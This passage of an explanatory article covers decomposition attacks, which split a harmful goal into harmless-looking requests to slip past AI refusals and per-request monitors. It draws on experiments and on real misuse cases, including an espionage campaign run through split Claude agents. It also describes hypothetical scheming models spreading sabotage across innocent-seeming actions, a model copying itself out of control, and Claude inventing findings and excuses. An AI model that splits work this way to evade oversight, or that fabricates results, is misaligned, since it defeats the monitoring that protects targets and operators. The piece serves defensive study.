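# Splitting a harmful goal into individually innocuous AI tasks

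## What it means to split a harmful goal into harmless-looking tasks

A decomposition attack is a way of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to help with a harmful task that it would refuse as a whole. The attacker divides the task into requests that each look acceptable, submits them separately and combines the answers. The same method can work on people. A burglar planning to break into a particular house might ask a neighbour when the family usually goes away, a locksmith how the locks on old front doors differ, and an alarm seller whether the alarm keeps working in a power cut. Only the burglar hears all three answers and knows what they are for. The other three each hear a question that honest people also ask, and none of them is careless in answering it.

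*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes two layers of defence against harmful requests that companies typically use when they offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The first is refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The second is a safety filter, a separate classifier that reads the model's inputs or outputs and can block either.

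These defences increasingly have to cover agents as well as chatbots. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for instance by running code or sending email. At each step, the model takes in the record so far and produces either text or a command to a tool, and the result of the command is added to the record for the next step. A harmful plan can therefore stretch over a long series of actions. In one test record that Pramod and colleagues built, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14 but doesn't send the stolen data to the attacker until message 68.

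### Three pieces and a sum

Write H for the harmful goal and A, B and C for the pieces it needs. Someone who holds all three can achieve H, and someone who holds only one cannot. Pramod and colleagues put this in logical notation for any number of requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ and a harmful intent $h$:

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \nvDash h \ \text{for every } i.$$

Together, the requests are enough to cause the harm, but no single request is. There are usually more than three. The 582 harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues took from an earlier collection were split into three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven.

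Even if each part of a harmful goal is insufficient on its own, a defender can refuse the parts that few people legitimately need. A detonator achieves nothing without explosives, yet a shop can refuse to sell detonators because few of its customers have a good reason to want one. The attack works when innocent people also want A, B and C for their own reasons, so that refusing any of them turns away legitimate users. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of three conditions for a suitable task. The protected model must refuse the task outright, the attacker's own weaker model must be unable to do it alone, and the task must split into requests that a filter ought to allow when it checks each one separately. The second condition excludes tasks for which the attacker never needed the protected model.

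The tasks that serve a harmful goal can be ordinary. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a report on a fraud in which people used language models to win remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, which honest job-seekers also ask for all the time.

### Why a better filter for single requests does not solve it

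Per-action monitoring means judging each request, output or action alone, with no memory of earlier ones. Computer scientists also call it stateless. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by three choices: which part of the record it receives, how often it judges, and the function that turns what it receives into a suspicion score. If the score reaches a threshold, the company blocks the request or sends it to a person for review. A per-action monitor of requests receives only the current request.

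Suppose a service has ten million users. In a given month, one user in a hundred wants piece A for an innocent reason, and the same is true of B and C. Ten other users are attackers who want all three. Requests for A then come from 100,000 innocent people and ten attackers. If the requests are worded identically, the monitor gives them all the same score. It can let them all through, which gives the attackers A, or block them all, which denies 100,000 people a legitimate answer to stop ten attackers. Blocking nine in every ten requests at random does no better, since it stops about nine of the attackers and turns away about 90,000 innocent users.

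Improving the classifier changes none of these figures. A better classifier is better at identifying what a user is requesting, but here the request is already clearly for A. The attacker differs from everyone else in what they already have and what they will do next, and the request contains neither. In the terms of Pramod and colleagues, the monitor would fail even with a perfect scoring function, because the company has given it the wrong part of the record.

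Two things make this problem a little easier for the defender. First, withholding one piece is enough to stop the attack, so if few innocent users want C, blocking it may be worthwhile. Second, attackers and innocent users seldom word their requests identically. An attacker's phrasing may be odd or typical of the program that split the goal. Brown and colleagues started with a filter that detected split requests only slightly better than chance, and it improved clearly after they trained it on samples of the same attack. But such gains depend on the attacker's habits, and an attacker can learn to ask for A in the same words as everyone else.

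### Widening the view: conversation, account, many accounts

The alternative is stateful monitoring, which judges a request or action together with earlier ones from the same conversation, account or group. In the example above, a stateful monitor would allow and record A and B, then block C when the same user asks for it. If people's innocent reasons for wanting the three pieces are unrelated, only one innocent user in a million wants all three, or ten out of ten million. To stop ten attackers, the service would then turn away ten innocent users instead of 100,000.

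That assumption is generous, because a person's interests are often related. An apprentice locksmith wants to know about both locks and alarms, and a security researcher may have a good reason to want every piece of an attack. So stateful monitoring also has a false alarm rate, the share of innocent requests or users that a monitor flags or blocks, and the people it wrongly blocks will tend to be specialists.

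How much a stateful monitor can do depends on how far back and how widely it looks. The narrowest scope is a single conversation, which is easy to monitor because the service already holds the whole text. But a user can easily escape this kind of monitoring by opening a new conversation for each piece of the task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates task-splitting with a would-be car thief who asks two questions about ignition switches in separate conversations. A monitor that starts afresh with each conversation would treat the questions as if they came from different people.

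The next scope is the account. Brown and colleagues assume a service that can link all of a user's requests, across every session, to one stable identifier. They judge the defence by whether it flags the attacker before the harmful task is complete. The obvious response for an attacker is to open more accounts.

To follow the attacker there, the defender needs linking, which is establishing that several requests or accounts belong to the same person or group. Sun and colleagues distinguish the set of requests that the service can tie together, by account, timing, network routing and so on, from the set of requests whose answers end up with the same party. The service can directly observe only the first set, and the two can differ. For example, a person with five accounts looks like five users, while an office that shares one login looks like one user with very wide interests.

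Grouping requests incorrectly can cause both missed attacks and false alarms. If the service splits an attacker's requests over several histories, no history contains all of A, B and C, and the service misses the attack. If it merges the histories of unrelated people, it will find A, B and C together even though nobody has combined them. A monitor that pooled the traffic of all ten million users would find a complete set almost at once, but this would not be evidence of an attack. Examining more requests together helps only if they are related.

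### How this differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts meant to make a model give an answer that its developer has forbidden. The attacker asks for that answer in a disguised or manipulative way. In a decomposition attack, as Sun and colleagues point out, the answers can all be permitted, so the attacker can ask for each one plainly. Some jailbreaks look similar because they spread over a long conversation, but they still aim at a forbidden answer, which a filter on the model's outputs has a chance of catching.

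Brown and colleagues fed jailbreak prompts and split requests to Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, and mapped the internal activity each produced. The jailbreak prompts fell close to questions that well-guarded models refuse. The split requests mostly fell among questions that such models answer, and more so when the attacker cut the task into more pieces.

Developers defend against jailbreaks by collecting prompts that worked and training the model to refuse them, a method known as adversarial training. It is imperfect, and Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing cat-and-mouse game, but each example contains a mistake that the model should not repeat. With a decomposition attack, the example would be an ordinary question followed by a good answer, and training the model to refuse it would deny that answer to everyone who asks the question.

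The meaning of "jailbreak" is not settled. Bengio and colleagues list splitting a task into innocuous subtasks as one kind of jailbreak, alongside several ways of disguising a request. That makes sense if the term covers every way around a safeguard. The narrower sense is more useful here, because a developer could in principle fix every jailbreak in that sense without preventing decomposition.

Attackers can split a harmful goal into small tasks and also lie about why they want them done. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who gave the company's model Claude small, innocent-seeming tasks without the context that would have revealed their purpose. They also told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was taking part in defensive testing. Anthropic calls this combination jailbreaking. The lie about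 its employer gave an innocent reason for tasks that might have looked suspicious even when small.

### Who intends the sum

So far, a human user has divided the task. Most research has studied this case since early papers by Glukhov and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, but the A, B, C structure does not require a human attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts the risks of advanced AI partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Sorting harm that builds up from harmless-looking pieces in the same way gives three origins.

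In misuse, the user has the bad intent and the model is a tool. The company that runs the model has to defend against this, but it cannot be sure which requests come from the same person or what that person does with the answers.

The bad intent may instead lie in the model. A scheming model, which pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides that it does so, could divide its plan into actions that each pass inspection. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic explains that it uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and assess newer models, and that in the worst case a model might undermine this work by planting bugs or designing flawed experiments. Each of these actions could pass for an honest mistake. Programmers and well-behaved models produce bugs every day, so a single bug is poor evidence of sabotage, just as a single question about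 locks is poor evidence of burglary. Linking the actions is easier than it is with outside users, because the company can keep the logs of its own systems. The main difficulty is telling sabotage from error. It also matters whether the harm needs many such actions or only one or two, and Anthropic lists diffuse and targeted sabotage as separate risks.

These categories can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's control. In that case, both the human and the model are dividing up the work.

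Separate tasks can also add up to a harm that nobody intends. Shah and colleagues use the term structural risks for harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, where no change to one party alone would have prevented the outcome. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulated version of this. Four copies of the same model each managed an electricity supply, with a surplus by day and a demand at night. They could save energy privately, cut their own consumption, and give to or draw from a shared reserve that refilled over time. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

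When the reserve could refill as fast as the agents' combined demand, all three model families in the experiment preserved it. When demand exceeded the fastest possible refill by a fifth, early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, and within five to seven rounds the reserve had dropped below the level at which it refills best. The agents then received worse service. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that, under the same rules, agents that gave enough weight to later rounds could have sustained the reserve.

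The set-up is stylised, and the agents had no instruction to protect the reserve, so the result is weak evidence of how often real systems will fail this way. But it shows that each withdrawal can be a reasonable response to an agent's instructions while the total harms every agent. A monitor that searches for bad intent will find none in such a case, however much of the history it receives, so the overseer has to track the level of the reserve.

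## Getting help from a model that refuses: experiments from 2023 to 2026

Research on decomposition attacks started with theory. When companies were adding filters to their first chatbots, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues concluded in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter could guarantee that users never obtain forbidden content, unless it made the model nearly useless. Researchers later tried to measure experimentally how much an attacker gains in practice.

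### Why filters on outputs cannot guarantee safety

Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter as a function that lets through permitted text and replaces anything else with permitted text, such as a refusal. Part of their argument concerns filters that judge a text by its meaning. When the text is a computer program, Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding what it does. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but people who write virus scanners face a similar difficulty. Glukhov and colleagues add that a model can follow instructions to disguise its output, and a filter designed without knowing which disguises the reader can undo would have to block everything or nothing.

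A filter that overcame all of this would still face what they call mosaic prompts. They treat a forbidden text w as a structure S filled with permitted parts:

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)$$

Their examples are malicious programs whose components all have ordinary uses. A filter can classify each component correctly, but it has no access to S, which is in the user's head. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov found a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Several robots can together poison someone while each does something innocent.

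Glukhov and colleagues accept that a filter that offers no guarantee may still stop most attackers. They recommend treating the matter as a security problem and managing it with access controls and user monitoring, as engineers manage other risks they can't eliminate.

Glukhov and colleagues also note that the attack is limited because the user has to know S. A chatbot that will print any letter of the alphabet can be used to produce any forbidden text, but only by someone who already knows which letters to ask for and in what order, and that person learns nothing. How dangerous a mosaic is therefore depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the parts and how much in putting them together, which they think has to be judged case by case.

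### Measuring what permitted answers give away

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers for the International Conference on Learning Representations, proposes a way to measure the danger. It distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary", such as someone attempting a jailbreak, succeeds when the model produces a particular forbidden output. An "inferential adversary" succeeds by working out the answer to a harmful question, whatever the model's outputs look like. A safety test that only counts forbidden outputs would miss the inferential adversary.

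To measure that adversary's success, let q be the harmful question, a\* its correct answer, and h the attacker's record of the questions they asked and the answers they received. The attacker's confidence in a\* is $p(a^*|q)$ before the exchange and $p(a^*|h,q)$ after it. Glukhov and colleagues define the impermissible information leakage as

$$\text{IIL} = p(a^*|h,q)\,\log\frac{p(a^*|h,q)}{p(a^*|q)}.$$

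The logarithm depends on how many times more confident the attacker has become. If the model only repeats what the attacker already believes, the ratio is 1 and the leakage is zero. The factor in front gives less weight to gains that leave the attacker unsure. Without it, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as a rise from 10% to 90%, because both are ninefold. With it, the first rise scores about 0.02 and the second about 1.98, using natural logarithms.

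Glukhov and colleagues used small open-weight models as attackers, which could put up to six questions to a much larger model, such as Llama 3.1 70B. The harmful questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers selected 744 questions that a safety classifier flagged when given the full question, and skipped those that the attacking model already answered with very high confidence.

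Splitting the questions leaked more information on average than PAIR, a standard automated jailbreak, and the filters flagged it less often. On one question, the attacking model's confidence in the right answer rose from 10% to 98.5% with split questions, compared with 80% with PAIR. Splitting also still worked on a version of Llama that had undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

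The multiple-choice format makes the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. Each question lists four candidate answers, so the attacker already has much of the structure S and only has to find which candidate fits. The experts who compiled WMDP also didn't consider its individual questions and answers dangerous knowledge. Even in this easier setting, the attack often failed. Many of the attacking models' sub-questions left out context that the larger model needed to answer them. Some WMDP questions asked for a single fact that can't be inferred from other facts, so the "sub-question" just repeated the original question.

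The paper also calculates what a guarantee against inferential adversaries would require. A provider would have to cap the expected leakage from each interaction at a small amount ε, for every harmful question and whatever the attacker believed beforehand. If the defence has no memory and the answers don't reinforce one another, the leakage from k interactions can reach kε. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the provider must then set ε to that limit divided by the number of questions an attacker might ask.

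The cap also limits what innocent users can learn. Let U be the information that an innocent user gains from a reply. Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound which, with their notation simplified, is

$$U \le \varepsilon + \inf\,(H + I).$$

Here H is the uncertainty that someone who already knew the attacker's answer would still have about the innocent user's answer. I is the information that the reply gives an attacker about harmless answers to the attacker's question. The infimum is the lowest value of the sum over all the harmful questions and attackers that the provider wants to guard against. For someone who asks how to bake bread, H is large and the cap barely limits the reply. For a vaccine researcher whose question has nearly the same answer as a weapon-maker's, H is close to zero, so the reply can provide little more than ε of useful information unless it happens to steer attackers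 towards harmless conclusions.

No company could compute this bound for a real product, because that would require a list of every harmful question and an estimate of what attackers already believe. But the bound gives stronger grounds for thinking that stopping attackers conflicts with serving honest specialists.

### Dividing the work between two models

Glukhov and colleagues had the attacker send every piece of the problem to the same protected model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) considered an attacker who uses several models. They observed that many harmful tasks combine a part that is hard but benign with a part that is easy but malicious. The attacker can give the hard part to a strong model, which will do it because the request is benign, and the easy part to a weaker model with poor safeguards. This makes more attacks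 possible, because only the pieces sent to the strong model have to look innocent.

The formal model by Jones and colleagues gives the attacker a set of models and a test r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o achieves the harmful goal. At each turn, the attacker looks at the record so far, chooses a model and a prompt, and receives an output. The attacker wins if some output passes the test within N turns. The version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 also defines a safe model as one that fails to accomplish the malicious task itself. An attacker can therefore achieve the harmful goal by combining a weak model and a strong model that are each safe by that definition.

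This threat model only makes sense if the attacker has limited abilities, because someone who can already write the malicious output could tell any model to copy it. Jones and colleagues therefore mainly studied automated misuse, in which a person fixes one strategy in advance and applies it to every task.

In the main experiment, the attacker wanted programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. Someone might contribute such a program to an open-source project to exploit it later. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, write 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws each, for 300 examples in total. A strong model wrote a harmless program for each exercise, and a weak model edited the flaw into it. For comparison, each model also attempted the task alone, both in one go and in the same two steps. The two-step comparison was necessary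 because dividing a task might make it easier even for a single model.

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded in 2.0% of cases when it attempted the whole task in one go and 3.3% when it did both halves of the split task. Together the two models succeeded in 42.7%, the largest gain among the fifteen pairs of weak and strong models that Jones and colleagues tested. Mistral 7B, a smaller open-weight model, succeeded in 24.3% of cases alone and 49.7% with Opus. Mixtral 8x7B improved only from 25.3% to 31.3%.

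GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Jones and colleagues admit that some of them struggled to judge the programs without a model's help, and say that paying experts to check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. GPT-4 may have overrated Opus's more polished code, but that would hardly explain a rise from 3% to 43%. In another experiment on explicit images, the researchers labelled the results themselves without knowing which system had produced them. On one of the three sets of prompts, the two image generators succeeded 30% of the time together, while neither succeeded more than 2% of the time alone.

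Jones and colleagues also had the weak model do the planning. It generated harmless tasks related to the harmful one, then used the strong model's solutions as worked examples. On 130 tasks that called for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Opus.

In both kinds of experiment, the improvement came from the strong model's knowledge, since dividing a task does not help in itself. Brown and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) that dividing a question lowered accuracy when the strong model was willing to answer it directly.

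### Letting a weaker model run the attack

All of these models are now old, and the attackers in both papers followed fairly rigid scripts. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, September 2026) tested a more flexible attacker on recent models.

Russinovich and colleagues ran the attacker's own model locally and altered its weights so that it no longer refused harmful requests. This model was given the goal, worked directly on the target and decided when to consult a stronger model. The stronger model received each question in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones. The stronger models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the cybersecurity tests, and GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 in the biology tests.

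They only counted a cybersecurity task if it met three conditions. As in the work of Sun and colleagues, the strong model had to refuse the task when asked for it outright, and the weaker model had to fail without help. The strong model also had to be able to solve the task, since otherwise there was no ability for the attacker to obtain. In the paper's notation, a task t counts for weaker model m and strong model f if

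$$S_{\text{raw}}(f,t)=1, \quad S_{\text{aligned}}(f,t)=0 \ \text{with an explicit refusal}, \quad S_{\text{harness}}(m,t)=0,$$

where S is 1 if the model solves the task in at least one of three attempts. The harness is the supporting software that keeps notes, runs commands and recovers from errors. The weaker model had the same harness with and without consultation, so that Russinovich and colleagues wouldn't mistake the benefits of better software for help from the consultant.

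The study took its tasks from two benchmarks, 43 from each. CyBench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player must find a hidden string of text. BountyBench uses flaws in real software projects, and a solution must work on the flawed version and fail on the repaired one.

GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the CyBench tasks. Gemma-4-31B, the best of the four weaker models, solved 18 of those with its harness alone, which left 14 on which GPT-5.5's help could make a difference. Gemma-4-31B solved 8 of those 14 with that help. The table shows how many qualifying tasks each weaker model solved with help.

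| Weaker model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

These numbers are small, and the percentages are hard to compare because each pair of models has its own list of qualifying tasks. But the two Gemma models can be compared directly on CyBench. With GPT-5.5 as the consultant, all 14 tasks that qualified for the larger model also qualified for the smaller one. The larger model solved eight of them and the smaller one solved none. The smaller model's two successes were on tasks that the larger model could do unaided.

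Size only partly explains how much a model gains from help. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 BountyBench tasks without help, but GPT-5.5's advice led to three more successes for Gemma and none for Qwen. Russinovich and colleagues examined one task that Gemma-4-31B solved and Muse-Glimmer-30B did not. In each of its successful runs, Gemma consulted the strong model three times. It inspected the files itself, asked about what was blocking it, tested the answer and moved on. Muse consulted Opus 18, 21 and 27 times in its three attempts. It repeatedly asked Opus to read files that only Muse could open, and kept asking about things Opus had already told it. It is fairly clear from the records what went wrong, but the two models also differ in training, so the comparison can't isolate a cause.

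Chance may account for some of the successes in the table. The researchers selected tasks that the weaker model had failed three times, then gave it up to three more attempts with a consultant. A model that solves a task one time in five will fail three attempts in a row about half the time, and if it gets three more unaided attempts, it will succeed about half the time. The researchers did not run a second round of unaided attempts on the selected tasks, which would have shown how often this happens. Chance is unlikely to explain all the successes, since the records show Gemma using the consultant's answers, but the true effect is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

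In the biological test, the models answered a series of harmful requests, and Grok-4.3 marked the answers out of 100 using an expert's marking scheme. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 on its own, 75.3 with the harness and 83.1 with the harness and either consultant. When the researchers put the requests to GPT-5.5 directly, it scored about zero because it or its filters refused.

The harness therefore added 13 points and the consultants about 8. Some of the harness's contribution may be an artefact, since the model also received information about the marking scheme in both harness conditions. In some runs Grok-4.3 marked answers it had helped write, though answers written with GPT-5.5's help did equally well. More importantly, the marks are for text, and Russinovich and colleagues caution that a higher score may not translate into greater real-world ability.

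### From test scores to real danger

The cybersecurity results depend on refusals that the researchers created. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 solved every qualifying task when asked directly under their normal safeguards. They refused only after Russinovich and colleagues added stricter instructions, which the researchers also attached to every split request. The researchers regard this as a conservative choice because the consultants helped despite the extra instructions. That reasoning is fair for testing whether split requests get past a refusal, but an attacker using the ordinary versions of these models would not have needed to split these tasks. In the biological test, GPT-5.5 refused under its normal safeguards, so the attack overcame a real barrier, although the evidence that it produced anything useful is weaker.

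An attacker also needs the skill to divide the task and reassemble the answers, which brings back the problem of the structure S. Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer had access to the same expertise as Gemma-4-31B but often could not use it. People seem to differ in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that researchers at the security company Cisco Talos examined criminals' prompt logs and found that what attackers got from AI depended largely on their existing ability.

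How much skill is needed depends partly on whether mistakes are easy to notice. When Gemma ran code from the consultant, the result showed at once whether it worked, and Gemma could then send a better question. Someone assembling a laboratory procedure from separate answers has to recognise errors from their own knowledge or discover them by trying the procedure. Success on hacking puzzles is therefore poor evidence that the same method would work in biology.

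However, attackers can increasingly get the skill by downloading a model. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose with the quality of both models, and Russinovich and colleagues expect larger local models to be better at planning and at using advice. But a better local model also needs less help, so the attack may not become steadily more valuable. GPT-5.5 could make a difference on 21 CyBench tasks for the smaller Gemma but only 14 for the larger. The attack is most useful when the local model can use the answers but couldn't complete the task without them. As open models improve, the tasks they still need help with will be harder, and consultation led to a solution for only one of the CyBench tasks labelled hard, with Muse-Glimmer. If open models become able to do a harmful task without help, the danger will remain, but it will have little to do with splitting requests.

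Some researchers cited by Jones and colleagues argue that developers should assess a model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what is already available elsewhere. The experiments measure what a model adds, but only over a low baseline, which is the attacking model's own knowledge, in some cases with a harness. None of them included a comparison group with a search engine, and a person with a web browser can find a great deal that a small language model doesn't know.

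The omission probably matters most for factual questions. Many of the sub-questions in the multiple-choice experiment were about textbook knowledge, and a search might have produced the same answers and nearly the same leakage. The omission probably matters less for programming, because a search engine is little help with a programming error that nobody has written about, whereas the consultants in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* could write code for the problem and run it before they replied. The gains on CyBench and BountyBench are therefore more likely to hold up in a comparison with web search than the gains in factual knowledge.

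## Split tasks in real attacks: an espionage campaign and criminals' prompt logs

The experiments tested splitting largely on its own. Real attackers split tasks, lie about their purpose and switch models, often all in the same operation. That makes it harder to tell how much the splitting contributed.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. It attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat puts the number at four.

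The hackers first built software that ran Claude Code and connected it to common security-testing tools. After a person entered a target, the software divided the intrusion into technical tasks, gave them to separate Claude agents, tracked their findings and used the results to set further tasks. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. The software held the plan and put the pieces together, as the attacker's weaker model had done in the experiments.

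Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated the work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

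Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, and it covers only the tactical work. People built the framework, and Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the whole system. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

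Splitting was only part of the reason Claude complied. Anthropic describes the hackers' lie about doing defensive testing as "the key". That is plausible because probing a company's network is legitimate only with the company's permission, and smaller probes need that permission too. Splitting probably helped by hiding from each agent the facts that would have made the lie hard to believe. But Anthropic does not report how Claude responded to either the lie or the splitting alone.

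It is also unclear how much the agents knew. Anthropic writes that Claude carried out individual tasks without access to the wider malicious context. But it also describes Claude as dividing the attack into tasks and keeping track of operations over several days. If a Claude agent divided the attack, it must have seen much of the plan, and the lie explains why it complied better than task splitting does.

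A monitor that looked beyond single tasks would have had plenty of evidence of an attack. In one operation, lasting two to six hours, Claude logged in to a database with stolen passwords, created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the data and sorted it by intelligence value. A genuine security test might include the first steps, but sorting a client's secrets by their value to a spy is hard to explain as defence. Monitoring across operations would also have shown the same group breaking into companies and governments in several countries.

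Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but doesn't specify which signal did so. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. The company first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its summary and corrected the error a day later. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. By then some intrusions had succeeded. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, told members of Congress that the attackers had used their network infrastructure to get around detection, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

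### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file signatures that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that it has agreements with.

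Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also complained about the missing indicators and noted that the hackers succeeded against only a few of their targets. He suggested that Claude's false reports might be the reason. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene, or what standard tools could have done without it.

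The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made its accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose provider was likely to notice. She thought the hackers may have wanted publicity.

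Most of this criticism concerns how new the attack was, how much the AI contributed and whether anyone can check Anthropic's account. It gives little reason to think that the campaign didn't happen, but the campaign lacks independent confirmation. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, adds little because it relies largely on Anthropic's own report. There is even less evidence about the role of splitting, because Anthropic has not published the prompts that it describes as innocent-looking.

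### Logs from the criminals' own machines

The Cisco Talos study of criminals' prompt logs provided better evidence on this point in August 2026. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of their users' prompts on the computers where they run, and Talos had collected many of these logs from people it considered malicious or suspicious. In some cases it recovered long conversations, and in others only the instruction files a user had written for the agent and the resulting tools. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude, but files on an attacker's machine can also show what the attacker did when one model refused.

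Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection, and it found no sophisticated tricks. Several methods succeeded, including splitting risky work across sessions and files, but most of the time users just claimed to have permission. It was often enough to say that they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws.

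In one case, an operator was sending messages posing as account updates to millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The model at first called this "phishing-adjacent". When told that the recipients were users of the operator's old service, it reversed its judgement completely and invented an explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. Talos found old complaints that the service had harvested people's address books. Splitting had no part in this reversal, because the conversation already showed what the operator was doing. A monitor reading it would have needed more scepticism or a way to check the operator's claim.

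Another user asked for software that floods servers with traffic until they fail, and said it was for testing the defences of a home network. The model built the basic tool. It began to object only afterwards, as the user's real targets and growing number of connected devices became apparent from the rest of the conversation. The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

The best example of splitting in the Talos study is Hephaestus, a framework that ran intrusions without human supervision. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen kinds of agent, with 15 written playbooks for different stages, and no agent received the full objective. Talos found several successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that a model had refused. Talos thinks this was mainly because the work was divided. That is plausible, but the models may also have complied because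 the operators worded their instructions to sound harmless and because legitimate security testers use similar software. A monitor that read all the agents' logs together would have seen a complete intrusion, but it would still have had to work out whether the target had agreed to it.

Refusals sometimes held. One model refused to test a company's systems without proof of authorisation from the novice using it. Another refused to look for weaknesses in an app on the messaging service Telegram, and the attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work. Monitoring by the first model's provider would not have revealed that later work.

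In the logs, users' existing skill also limited what they achieved. The user with the Android TVs didn't understand the code and had to persuade the model to help with every repair. The bulk mailer knew the email business well but was a weak programmer. The platform failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began limiting its messages. A third user had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website and found none that worked. Talos contrasts these users with skilled ones who built highly effective platforms for breaking into systems.

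Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, seems to contradict this. It states in a heading that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and it describes a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, who used Claude to get inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked at a year of such cases at Anthropic and found that the most dangerous users stood out more for how they organised the AI's work than for their technical ability. Organising an intrusion requires knowing how its pieces fit together, which the novices in the Talos logs mostly didn't.

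### When a model refuses the whole and helps with the parts

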